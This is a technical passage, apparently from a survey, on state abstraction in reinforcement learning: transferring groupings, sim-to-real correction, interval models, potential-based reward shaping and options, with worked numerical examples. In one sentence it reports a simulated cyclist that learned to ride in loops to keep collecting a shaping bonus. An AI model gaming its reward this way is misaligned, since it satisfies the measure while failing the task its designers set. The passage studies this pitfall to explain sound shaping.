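Walsh and colleagues' General Abstraction Transfer Algorithm (GATA) reuses groupings of states from earlier tasks. It solves a sample of these source tasks, groups their states by one of Li and colleagues' criteria, and keeps only the variables that at least one of the groupings needs. GATA transfers the grouping but not the values or the policy, which the agent learns afresh. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe two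 grid worlds that show why this matters. In both, reaching a green tile gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, but stepping on a red tile gives −10 in the first world and −1 in the second. Suppose the agent can reach the green tile in two steps by crossing a red one, or in six steps by going around, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Going around has a discounted return of 5.9 in both worlds, while crossing has a return of −1 in the first and 8 in the second. An agent that copies the best policy from the first world therefore goes around in the second, and its return is 2.1 lower than if it had crossed. An agent that copies only the distinction between red and green tiles can learn to cross.

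The choice of criterion still determines whether that learning can succeed. In Walsh and colleagues' grid, the smallest model keeps only X and gives a suboptimal policy, because it puts rows with different values in the same block and so hides where a vertical move leads, as in Jong and Stone's example. Walsh and colleagues measure transfer by a speedup ratio, the expected time to find an optimal policy without transfer divided by the expected time with it. The ratio is 0 for the model that keeps only X, because the agent never finds an optimal policy, and at least 1 with $Q^*$- or $a^*$-irrelevance.

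Even a sound criterion can drop a variable that the new task needs, if no source task needed it. Suppose wall colour is irrelevant in 19 buildings out of 20. In the remaining building, one room in ten is blue and has a hole in the floor, and stepping forward there gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. With ten source buildings, the chance that colour is irrelevant in all of them is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and GATA then drops colour. In the building with holes, the abstract MDP without colour gives stepping forward a value of about 0.65. If the alternative were a detour worth 0.6, the robot would step forward in every room and receive −1 in the blue ones.

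This requires both an unusual target and an unlucky sample, which together have a probability of $0.05 \times 0.6$, or 3%. With ten source tasks, the probability for one variable can't exceed 3.5%, however common the unusual tasks are. But a problem may have many such variables, and with fifty independent ones at 3% each, the chance that at least one fails in this way is 78%. These figures assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the source tasks. If it doesn't, the sample puts no limit on the error.

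Sharing more states between tasks increases this risk. Vereecken and colleagues show that an abstraction can allow a better policy than another only if it separates some states that the other merges. They propose grouping states across tasks when every fixed sequence of actions has the same expected outcomes. They prove that transfer is then optimal if reacting to what happens is no better than following a fixed plan. Otherwise, transfer may not be optimal. For example, an agent might bet on a coin toss, and see the coin land before betting in one state but not in another. Any fixed bet has the same expected outcome in both states, but an agent that sees the coin can win every time.

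### A simulator without the robot's legs

Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, study robots that learn in a simplified simulator and then act in the real world. The simulator represents one of these robots, a small humanoid called the NAO, as a point with a position and a velocity on a flat floor, while its real state has about 30 dimensions, including its joint positions. A NAO that is standing steadily and one about to fall after a sharp turn can have the same position and velocity, yet they need different actions.

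The simulated point follows every command perfectly, so the best policy in the simulator passes close to corners. A real walking robot following that policy drifts and hits the wall.

The usual remedy is to record real transitions and adjust the simulator until its next states match them. This works when the simulator has the right variables but the wrong parameters. Here, the next abstract state also depends on variables the simulator leaves out, so no single correction is right for every real state that maps to the same abstract state.

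In the carpeted room from the first section, suppose the robot can't see the wall colour and can also take a side route worth 0.75. A simulator with one probability of success for each forward step has to use some average. If it uses 0.5, the rate on first attempts, stepping forward seems worth 0.82, so the robot keeps stepping forward and earns 0.76. If it uses 0.32, the rate over all attempts, stepping forward seems worth 0.74, so the robot takes the side route immediately and earns 0.75. The best plan is to try one step and take the side route if it fails, which earns 0.79. No simulator with a fixed probability can lead to this plan, because a failed step changes nothing in the simulator. A robot that could see the colour would earn 0.81, so remembering a single failure recovers about half of the loss.

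Deng and colleagues therefore make both the correction and the policy depend on the history of abstract states and actions. Their method, ASTRA, works as follows:

1. Record trajectories of the real robot, and convert each state to an abstract state.
2. For each real transition, reset the simulator to the same abstract state, take the same action, and record where the simulator goes.
3. Train a recurrent neural network, which summarizes the history so far in a list of numbers. From this summary, the network must predict the real reward, the next summary, and the correction that turns the simulator's next state into the real one.
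4. Train a policy in the corrected simulator, with the summary as its input.
5. Train another network to produce matching summaries from the real robot's full state, so that the policy can run on the robot.

The NAO had to walk through a maze in one test and kick a ball into a goal in another. Each method had three training runs, with 20 trials per run.

| Method | Maze success | Ball-kicking success |
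|---|---|---|
| Simulator policy, no correction | 27% | 7% |
| Learning from the real data only | 17% | 5% |
| COMPASS, which varies the simulator's parameters at random | 50% | 40% |
| NAS, a history-based correction that predicts only the next state | 53% | 37% |
| ASTRA | 73% | 56% |

With three runs per method, the small differences between COMPASS and NAS mean little. In the ball-kicking task, their results varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs, compared with 5 for ASTRA. Deng and colleagues attribute ASTRA's success in the maze partly to more cautious paths, which averaged 12.3 metres, against 10.9 without correction. But NAS and COMPASS took slightly longer paths than ASTRA and failed more often, so caution alone can't explain ASTRA's success.

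In a simulated experiment, Deng and colleagues trained policies on a moving point and transferred them to a four-legged robot in a long maze, with ten runs per method. ASTRA succeeded in 40% of trials. Its success rate fell to 29% without the reward prediction and to 35% without the prediction of the next summary. NAS, which uses neither prediction, succeeded in 27%. Evidently, a history summary that predicts the next position can still lack information that matters for reward.

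ASTRA needs real data and a known mapping from real to abstract states. In the long maze, increasing the recorded trajectories from 150 to 300 raised the success rate by less than 10%. Deng and colleagues also warn that history may not be enough if the simulator leaves out too much. The resulting policy can take different actions in the same block after different histories, so it is not a lifted policy in the earlier sense.

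### Choosing between a coarse and a fine grouping

A coarse grouping can be better than a fine one because each of its blocks collects more data. *The Implications of State Aggregation in Deteriorating Markov Decision Processes* (Pollack and Steimle, 2024) simulates a chronic disease with 100 levels of health. At each level, a doctor can wait or intervene, and the best rule is to intervene at level 24 or below. The paper estimates models with different groupings from the records of 10 to 1,000 simulated patients. The finest models had the most potential, but coarser ones were preferable when data were scarce. Errors in the estimated probabilities can also make a model alternate between waiting and intervening around the true threshold, which a doctor would find hard to interpret.

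Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this trade-off precise. An agent estimates an abstract MDP from a fixed dataset and follows its optimal policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are $K$ blocks and $m$ actions, with at least $n$ samples of every action in every block. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

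$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2Km}{\delta}}\;\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest difference between a ground state's reward and its block's average, and $\varepsilon_T$ is the corresponding difference in block-to-block probabilities, summed over blocks. These two terms make up the approximation error, which does not shrink with more data. The last term is the estimation error, which does shrink with more data and is smaller for coarse groupings because they have a larger $n$.

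Suppose there are 100 ground states and four actions, and a coarse grouping has 10 blocks with the right transitions but rewards that are off by up to 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and evenly spread data, the bound is smaller for the coarse grouping until there are about 10 million samples. At that point, both bounds are about 28, although no policy can have a value above 10. The formula therefore roughly describes the trade-off, but its numbers are far too pessimistic to use directly.

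An agent can't compute the bounds because it doesn't know $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_T$, so Jiang and colleagues use a statistical test instead. The agent solves the coarse model, then updates its action values once using the rewards and transitions of the fine model. If the coarse values are right for the fine model, the update barely changes them. The agent switches to the fine grouping only if some value changes by at least twice the fine model's estimation error. They prove that the loss bound of the chosen grouping is within a factor proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$ of the better grouping's. In the example above, the agent would switch at about 86 million samples, about eight times as many as the bounds suggest.

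The guarantee holds when each candidate refines the one before it, the test compares them from coarse to fine, and the data include every action in every state. It is also relative to the candidates, so the test still returns one of them if all are poor.

Testing each candidate's policy on separate data would avoid these restrictions, but it requires a great deal of data. If each action is chosen at random from four, only about one ten-step trajectory in a million follows a given policy throughout.

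An agent with only one abstraction can't compare it with others, but it can control how it explores. Optimistic learning algorithms assume that an action is good until they have enough data on it. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) analyses such an algorithm running unchanged on blocks. The abstraction error adds to the usual loss from learning, and the agent doesn't need to know how large the error is.

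### Lower and upper values

Averaging a block's rewards and transitions hides how much they vary, whereas an interval model keeps their ranges. Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues, in *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes*, describe the version that Robert Givan and colleagues developed. For each block and action, the model records the lowest and highest reward of any state in the block, and the lowest and highest probability of moving to each other block. Planning with the worst case in these ranges gives a lower bound on the optimal value of every ground state in a block, and planning with the best case gives an upper bound.

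In the carpeted room, a forward step from the far block succeeds with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The block's lower value is therefore 0.64 and its upper value 0.88, the true optimal values of far-blue and far-red. An averaged model gives a single value between them and does not show that the colours differ.

The gap between the lower and upper values also limits the loss. The policy that is best in the worst case earns at least the lower value in every ground state, and no policy earns more than the upper value, so the lifted policy loses at most the difference. That is 0.24 here, whereas the bound based on the variation of $Q^*$ was 47. If the side route is worth 0.75, the worst-case policy takes it, and the interval runs from 0.75 to 0.88. The policy then loses 0.13 in red rooms, the full width of the interval. The intervals can also rule out actions. If the side route were worth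 only 0.5, which is below the lower value of stepping forward, it couldn't be the best action in any state of the block.

### When a finer grouping gives worse values

Splitting blocks, the natural response to wide intervals, can make the estimates worse. Tagorti and colleagues found this after setting out to prove that splitting can only improve them.

Their example for averaged models has 1,000 states, a goal, a single action and no discounting. State 1 gives a reward of 0 and leads to the goal. States 2 to 10 each give a reward of 0 and lead to the next state. States 11 to 1,000 each give a reward of 1 and lead to the goal. The true value is therefore 0 for state 1 and 1 for states 2 to 1,000. The results below use equal weights.

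| Grouping | Values of the blocks | Average error per state |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 states together | 0.999 | 0.0020 |
| States 1 to 10, and states 11 to 1,000 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.0050 |
| State 1, states 2 to 10, and states 11 to 1,000 | 0, 1 and 1 | 0 |

Splitting the single block in two makes the average error 2.5 times as large. In the large block, the bad state has very little weight. In the block of ten, one state in ten leads to the goal with no reward and one in ten leads to the good block, so the two outcomes are equally likely in the averaged model, although none of states 2 to 10 leads to state 1. A further split that separates state 1 removes the error.

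The example has only one action, so it needs a second to show that splitting the block can make the policy worse. Suppose the agent can also leave any state for the goal and receive a reward of 0.7. With one block, it carries on everywhere, which is wrong only in state 1. With two blocks, it leaves at once from states 1 to 10, which is wrong in nine of them. If every state is equally likely at the start, the split raises the average loss from 0.0007 to 0.0027. But it lowers the largest loss in any one state from 0.7 to 0.3, so whether it makes the policy worse depends on where the agent starts.

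Interval models have a similar problem, because splitting a block can widen the bounds on its states' values. In Tagorti and colleagues' example, three states each give a reward of 1 and have a total probability of exactly 0.7 of moving to one of the three. Otherwise, the process ends. With all three states in one block, the lower and upper values are both 3.33, the exact value. Putting states 1 and 2 in one block and state 3 in another gives intervals of 2.89 to 3.89 and 3.02 to 3.72. The finer model records a separate range for the probability of moving to each block, and together these ranges allow the total probability of staying among the three states to be anything from 0.65 to 0.75. The other two ways of splitting the states into two blocks also widen the intervals.

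Tagorti and colleagues prove that splitting a block never loosens the interval bounds when transitions are deterministic. In *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, Dearden and Boutilier build abstract MDPs by deleting variables with little effect on reward, and show that their loss bound is always tighter for less abstract models. They keep every variable that can influence one they have kept, so transitions between blocks are exact and only the rewards vary within a block. Splitting a block can therefore only narrow the range of its rewards.

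With any interval model, an agent can avoid the problem by keeping the old bounds when it splits a block. The old and new bounds are both valid for every ground state, so the agent can use the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds. In the three-state example, it would keep the exact value of 3.33.

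## Using an unreliable abstraction as a guide while learning in the original problem

An agent can avoid inheriting an abstraction's errors by using the abstraction only to decide what to try first. It keeps a separate table entry for every ground state and action, learns those entries from real experience, and uses the abstract MDP to guess where the reward is. If the guess is wrong, the agent explores the wrong places for a while. But it can still learn the optimal policy because it can choose different actions in different states of the same block. The final table is as large as it would be without an abstraction, so the abstraction can reduce exploration but not memory.

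### Extra reward for progress

One way to give hints is to add to the reward. In potential-based shaping, a designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives each ground state a number. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this addition never changes which policies are optimal. Suppose the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ and collects rewards with a discounted total of $G$. Its total with shaping is

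$$G' = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big[r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = G + \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of $\gamma$, so it cancels. If the process never ends and $\Phi$ is bounded, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't affect. Every policy's value from $s$ therefore falls by the same $\Phi(s)$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ becomes $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ for every action.

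The previous section described a building where one room in ten is blue and has a hole in the floor. The colour-blind abstract MDP gives the far block a value of 0.65, and its lifted policy steps into the hole. Suppose the robot instead keeps separate entries for red and blue rooms and uses 0.65 only as the potential of both far states. In a blue room, stepping forward has a value of −1 and the detour has a value of 0.6. With shaping, these values become −1.65 and −0.05. The potential is wrong for blue rooms, but it lowers both values equally, so the robot still learns to take the detour.

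Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other extra reward for transitions can make a suboptimal policy look optimal unless the designer assumes more about the MDP. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported that their simulated cyclist had learned to ride in loops to keep collecting a bonus. Potential-based rewards can also be positive all the way around a loop. For example, an agent that stays in a state with potential −1 receives $1-\gamma$ on every step. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the discounted sum of these rewards is the same for every policy, so an agent gains no more from them by looping than by doing anything else.

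In Q-learning, potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that instead starts with its entries for each state $s$ higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experience, both change their entries by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between a state's entries, as they do in most exploration rules. Using abstract values as a potential is therefore the same as starting with them in the table and letting real experience correct them.

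Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that, for policy gradient methods, shaping is equivalent to subtracting the potential $\Phi(s)$ from the action values as a baseline. This doesn't change the expected direction of each step, and it reduces the noise if the potential is close to the true value.

### When episodes end early

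If the episode stops after $n$ steps, the cancellation leaves $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$. The agent's actions determine $s_n$, so this term can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two actions in a state with potential 0. One action ends the episode with reward 0 in a state with potential 1,000, and the other ends it with reward 100 in a state with potential 10. The shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, which are 900 and 109 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent learns to prefer the ending with reward 0 whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

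Grześ earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this only moves the problem back by one state, because the sum then ends with $\gamma^{n-1}\Phi(s_{n-1})$. Counting the potential of the last state as 0 fixes the problem. The last shaping reward is then $-\Phi(s_{n-1})$, which, once discounted, cancels that term, and $G'$ is $G - \Phi(s_0)$ again. This applies to episodes that reach a time limit as well as to those that end naturally. A state where one episode stops keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

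With this repair, the potential can be anything and can even change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes the potential from a model that interprets images and text, and the guarantee holds even if the model's judgements are wrong.

### A potential taken from the abstract MDP

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) uses the optimal values of a supplied abstract MDP as the shaping potential, $\Phi(s) = \bar V^*(\phi(s))$. The designer doesn't have to specify which ground actions correspond to an abstract action such as "go to the next room". The method also works with a chain of abstractions, each guiding learning in the next, more detailed one.

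They deliberately leave out Grześ's repair. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. With the repair, every episode that misses the goal has a return of $-\Phi(s_0)$, whether it ended next to the goal or where it started. Without it, episodes that end closer to the goal have higher returns, so the agent still has an incentive to move towards the goal. But the policy that is best for these rewards may not be optimal in the ground MDP.

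Cipollone and colleagues therefore run two learners on the same experience. The guided learner receives the shaped rewards and chooses the actions. The plain learner receives the original rewards and supplies the final policy. This works with any off-policy algorithm, meaning one that, like Q-learning, can learn the optimal policy from data that a different policy generates. As long as the guided learner keeps trying every action with some probability, the plain learner converges to an optimal policy, however bad the abstraction is.

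Canonaco and colleagues argue that goal problems don't need the second learner, which doubles the computation. If the goal has potential 0, an episode that reaches it on step $k$ has a shaped return of $\gamma^{k-1} - \Phi(s_0)$, so shorter routes still have higher returns. They prove that shaping without the repair preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within the time limit. In their test on Cipollone and colleagues' eight-room map, a single shaped learner did better than the pair. One likely reason is that the plain learner receives no shaping rewards, so its entries change only as the reward for the goal spreads back through the table.

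The theorem doesn't cover policies that sometimes miss the goal. Suppose $\gamma = 0.98$, the time limit is 70 steps, and half of all attempts to enter the goal end in a pit with potential 0. An abstraction that omits the pit gives the state next to the goal a potential of 0.9. Without the common $-\Phi(s_0)$ term, the shaped return is $0.5 \times 0.98^{59} \approx 0.15$ for an attempt on step 60 and $0.98^{70} \times 0.9 \approx 0.22$ for waiting beside the goal until time runs out. A single shaped learner can therefore learn to wait, which earns no reward in the ground MDP. An unshaped learner trained on the same data would still learn to make the attempt.

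For problems that aren't goal problems, Canonaco and colleagues prove that a long enough time limit keeps the optimal policy optimal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, potentials up to 100 and a gap of 1 between the best and second-best policies, about 530 steps are enough. However, the designer usually doesn't know the gap.

### What makes an abstraction a good guide

The abstraction can't prevent the plain learner from converging, but it affects how useful the data are. Cipollone and colleagues define the exploration loss as the largest amount, over all ground states, that an agent loses by following the policy that is best for the shaped rewards instead of an optimal policy. For goal problems in which the abstract goals correspond exactly to the ground goals, they prove that this loss is at most

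$$\frac{2\,|\bar S|\,(\varepsilon + \gamma\nu)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $|\bar S|$ is the number of blocks. The term $\nu$ measures how much it matters where the agent enters a block. For each block and each of its neighbours, the optimal values of the states where the agent can enter the block from that neighbour all lie within $\nu$ of a single number. If the blocks are rooms and a single doorway joins each neighbouring pair, $\nu = 0$. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how differently the two policies leave a block. It is the largest difference, over all starting states, other blocks and $k$, between the two policies' probabilities of staying in the starting block for $k$ steps and then entering the other block.

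The proof treats a policy as a set of options, one for each block, that stop when the agent leaves the block. The value of such an option depends only on when the agent leaves and which block it enters, up to an error of at most $\nu$ from the exact state it enters. Using the wrong option once loses at most $2|\bar S|(\varepsilon+\gamma\nu)/(1-\gamma)$, and doing so repeatedly contributes the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

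With eight rooms, $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\nu = 0$, the bound is $40{,}000\,\varepsilon$. No policy in a goal problem can have a value above 1, so the bound is vacuous unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.000025. This requirement is severe because $\varepsilon$ depends on exact timing. If moves never fail, and one policy leaves a room after eight steps and the other after nine, $\varepsilon$ is 1, although the delay reduces the value by only 2%. Canonaco and colleagues add that the bound is not useful for abstractions with 100,000 states, which are easy to reach in video games. Calculating $\varepsilon$ also requires the optimal policy. The bound concerns the quality of the policy that gathers the data, not the number of steps that learning takes.

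### Tests with accurate and inaccurate guides

Cipollone and colleagues tested the method on grid maps in which moves fail 4% of the time and the abstract MDP has one state per room. They averaged ten runs per method and counted the steps the agent spent learning the abstract MDP. With four rooms and episodes of up to 50 steps, all methods learned fairly easily. With eight rooms and episodes of up to 70 steps, ordinary Q-learning had not converged after 300,000 steps. The guided agent converged steadily, and faster than Delayed Q-learning, a variant with a proven limit on learning time. To make Delayed Q-learning competitive, the researchers had to set one of its parameters far below the value the proof requires, so the version they tested lacks that guarantee. On the same map, adding Grześ's repair to the shaping noticeably slowed learning.

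A further experiment used two flawed versions of the eight-room abstraction. One had a false passage from the pink region straight to the goal. The other also had a false passage from the blue room to the pink region, so the blue room, which the agent should avoid, seemed to be on a short route to the goal. Q-learning took longer with each added error but still converged to the desired policy in both cases. Even the worse abstraction was better than exploring without a guide. These results are encouraging, but they come from one map with two kinds of error, and the rest of the abstraction was still correct.

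In the hardest test, a simulated robot had to visit two rooms in order and, if a room's door was open, go in and interact with anyone inside. The robot's position and speed were continuous, so it learned with a neural network, guided by a shaping potential from a grid version of the task. It learned much better than a robot without shaping. But the reported results are for the guided learner's policy, which has no guarantee, not the plain learner's.

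Canonaco and colleagues used a single shaped learner on three Atari games. They wrote simplified versions of the games by hand, solved them, and used the resulting values as shaping potentials for a small neural network that takes the game's memory as input. They compared it with the same network without shaping and with a larger network that takes the screen as input.

| Game | What the abstraction omits | Abstract states | Result with shaping |
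|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Cars | 177 | Faster than without shaping, but a lower final score than the screen-reading network |
| Q\*Bert | Enemies | 1,172,830 | Matched the screen-reading network with about a quarter of the experience |
| Venture | Enemies, and everything inside the rooms | 106,929 | Best of the three by a wide margin |

Shaping helped most in Venture, where the player must carry out a long plan before receiving any reward. Canonaco and colleagues decided against an abstraction without monsters for the inside of Venture's rooms. The monsters there are aggressive enough to determine the best route to the treasure, so ignoring them would have given misleading feedback. The game results therefore measure how well shaping works when the designers have already judged the abstraction's errors harmless.

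*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) tests larger errors more systematically, deriving a potential from the energy of a simulated physical system whose parameters are wrong. Without shaping, the average area under the learning curve was −147.8, and a potential from the correct simulator raised it to −91.3. Potentials from faulty simulators did almost as well until the error reached 300%, where the score fell to −100.5. Random potentials of similar size did worse than the real one, so extra reward alone doesn't explain the gain. The paper also warns that learning works so well with a faulty model that a successful training run is unlikely to reveal the fault.

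*Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2025) suggests why an inaccurate model can still be a good guide. A simulator may predict a robot's movements badly but still rank situations in roughly the right order, and the ranking guides exploration. The method uses the simulator's values to guide a real robot and shortens the horizon over which the robot adds up rewards. The shorter horizon speeds up learning but biases the result, so the method is nearly optimal only under extra conditions on the simulator's ranking.

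### Changing the environment itself

*Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2020) uses an abstraction in a way that looks similar but gives a different guarantee. The method takes an abstraction and a policy on its blocks. It builds an abstract MDP that is as close as possible to the original problem, subject to the policy's action in each block being better than any other by at least $\delta$. It then gives every ground state the rewards and transitions of its block and trains the agent in this altered environment, where the abstraction is a bisimulation by construction.

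The loss in the original environment is at most the loss of the supplied policy plus a term that shrinks to zero as the agent learns the altered environment better. The supplied policy's loss doesn't shrink. In the building with holes, a designer who supplies the colour-blind policy would train the robot to step into the hole, and more training would make it do so more reliably. This method makes an agent learn a good policy quickly when the designer already knows one, but it doesn't protect the agent if the designer supplies a bad one.

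In the experiment, an agent moved left or right along 15 cells and collected objects. A star gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, a plus sign gave 0.04, and a dot gave 0.1 or −0.1 at random. The abstraction kept only the positions of the agent and the star, which reduced 50,625 states to 225. Over 30 runs, environment shaping did better than both ordinary training and potential-based shaping. But environment shaping was given an optimal policy, heading for the star, while the potential came from a policy the learner had found itself. The comparison therefore reflects better prior knowledge as much as a better method, and it doesn't test an unreliable abstraction.

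### Abstractions that the agent can decline

A designer can offer the abstraction as an extra action instead of adding to the reward. In Jong and Stone's method, the agent keeps its ordinary actions in every ground state and can also choose an option, during which it ignores some of the state variables. Outside the option it still sees every variable, so it avoids the failure in their four-state example, where merging states hid the difference between a good and a bad outcome.

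Adding options can't lower the optimal value, since all the original actions are still available, or raise it, since an option is only a sequence of ordinary actions. The agent can therefore learn to avoid a bad option as it would any other bad action.

Their method finds the abstractions automatically from an earlier task. A variable is irrelevant in a state if some action is optimal there whatever the variable's value. A single run of Q-learning can't reliably show this, because it nearly always gives one of two equally good actions a slightly higher estimate, and which one can vary from state to state. Jong and Stone therefore run Q-learning 25 times and apply a statistical test, the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, to each pair of actions. They reject irrelevance if, for every action, the data show at the 0.05 significance level that it is worse than some other action for at least one value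 of the variable. They also describe a method that needs less experience but much more computation. It estimates a probability distribution over possible MDPs from one run, samples MDPs from it and solves each one.

They applied the first method to a noisy version of Taxi, in which moves go sideways 20% of the time and the passenger may change destination after the taxi sets off. Each run needed about 75,000 steps to converge. The tests correctly showed that the destination doesn't matter while the passenger is waiting. With the passenger on board, it mattered in all but four squares, where walls make north the best move for every destination.

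Testing every set of variables in every state would take too long, so they tested only the states on 20 trips and used a rule-learning program to generalize. A typical run produced these rules.

| What the taxi may ignore | When |
|---|---|
| Its column | It is in row 1 with a passenger for the Red square |
| Its row | It is in column 4 with a passenger on board |
| The destination | The passenger is not on board |
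| The passenger's location and destination | It is in column 1, in row 1 or 2 |

The rule about the taxi's row is too general. In column 4, the right-hand edge of the grid, going left is usually best, but if the passenger wants to go to the Green square in the top right corner, the taxi should drive up the column. Other rules depend on details of the map. For example, the rule about the taxi's column holds only because all the walls in the original grid are vertical.

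Each rule becomes an option that can start anywhere in the region the rule describes. The option stops when the taxi leaves the region and otherwise has a 0.01 chance of stopping on each step, so the agent can't get trapped in a bad abstraction for long. When the option stops, its own learner receives a bonus equal to the agent's current estimate of the value of the state reached. The option therefore pursues the same goal as the agent, using fewer variables.

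Jong and Stone then moved the options to 10×10 grids with random horizontal and vertical walls, where the agent had to learn the options' policies again. Over 25 trials of up to a million steps, the agent with options converged to an optimal policy much faster than ordinary Q-learning, although it had more values to learn. The rule about the destination probably explains much of the gain. The larger grid has 1,600 states in which the passenger is waiting, and ignoring the destination leaves 400, so the agent can use four times as much experience to update each entry inside the option. After each ordinary move, the agent also updates the entries of every option that covers the current state, even those it hasn't chosen. The over-general rule must have been even less useful in the larger grid, where column 4 is near the middle, but it didn't stop the agent from learning.

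### How long a bad guide can delay learning

The guarantees for the plain learner, shaping and options all apply in the limit of unlimited experience. They don't bound the time an agent needs to overcome a bad hint, and simple arithmetic shows that this time can be very long.

Suppose a room is a dead end with no reward, but the abstraction gives it a potential of 1. By Wiewiora's result, the agent behaves as if every Q-table entry for the room started at 1. Each update replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of an entry with $\gamma$ times the best entry in the next cell, so the entries shrink by a factor of about $1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)$ per update. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, this factor is 0.999, and halving an entry takes about 690 updates. A room of 25 cells with four actions has 100 entries, so the agent may spend about 69,000 steps there before the entries fall to half their starting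 value. In Cipollone and colleagues' eight-room test, the guided agent trained for 290,000 steps in total.

A potential that is too low can be worse. Suppose the only way to the goal is a five-step corridor, and the abstraction wrongly gives the corridor a potential of 0 and the rest of the map a positive one. The entries elsewhere shrink towards 0 but never fall below it, so the action with the highest entry always leads back out of the corridor. An agent that picks among four actions at random 10% of the time takes a particular non-preferred action with probability 0.025, so it gets through the corridor in five consecutive steps about once in 100 million attempts. Wiewiora warns that a Q-learner whose entries start too low may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem to first reach a goal.

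Reward shaping can fail to help even when the potential is the true $V^*$. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this potential on a 25×25 grid, where it makes the shaped reward 0 for an optimal move and negative for any other. When the table of action values started at 1, every untried action looked better than the optimal one, so the agent had to try them all repeatedly. When it started at −1, the entry for even a bad move rose after the agent tried it, so the agent stuck with whichever move it had tried first. Neither version converged within 100,000 steps, while a table that started at 0 converged quickly. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends, and they choose the constant to match the starting table and the usual reward per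 step. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) reports a similar conclusion from earlier work, that for an agent that explores with occasional random actions, learning speed depends on how optimistic the starting table is compared with the potential.

A potential that is never below $V^*$ avoids the corridor problem. Grześ cites a result by Asmuth and colleagues that such a potential preserves the guarantees of algorithms that explore by assuming the best about anything they haven't tried enough. The upper values of the interval model described in the previous section meet this condition. They can still lead the agent into dead ends, but they never make the states on the way to the goal look worse than they are.

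## Turning abstract moves into behaviour in the original problem

In most of the abstractions so far, an abstract action is a single ground action, so merging two states is risky if that action has different effects in them. An abstract action can also be "go to the next room", which takes many steps, and the right steps depend on where in the room the robot is standing. One step left can have different effects in two states even if the robot has a good way to the next room from both. An abstract MDP with such actions is useful if the robot can get from room to room about as quickly and reliably as the abstract MDP predicts.

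Options are suited to carrying out abstract moves because they can take different actions in different states of a block. In Starre's coffee robot problem, one action per column was not enough, because a trashcan stood in the middle of the grid. An option for "move to the next column" goes straight across from the top and bottom rows, and around the trashcan from the middle row. The resulting behaviour is not a lifted policy, because its actions depend on more than the current block.

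### Options that start and end at block boundaries

*Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar et al., 2020) studies options that can start anywhere in one block and stop as soon as the agent leaves it. Choosing one such option per block gives an ordinary ground policy, in which the agent always takes the action prescribed by its current block's option. Options that can run across several blocks don't generally give such a policy, because the agent's next action, and therefore a state's value, may depend on which option is still running.

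With block-to-block options, any grouping of the states still allows an optimal policy. In principle, each block can have an option that follows an optimal policy for the original problem until the agent leaves the block, and using these options in every block is optimal. This is true even if all the states form one block. The difficulty is then in finding the options rather than in choosing the grouping.

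Suppose that in each block the agent has at least one option that is nearly as good as the optimal one. Specifically, running it once from any state in the block and acting optimally afterwards loses at most $\varepsilon$. The best policy over the options then loses at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

If running each chosen option once and then acting optimally loses at most $\varepsilon$, the policy over options loses at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$ in total, because each option starts at least one step after the previous one. This condition is close to necessary. If a policy over the options loses at most $\eta$ in every state, then running its option once and acting optimally afterwards also loses at most $\eta$.

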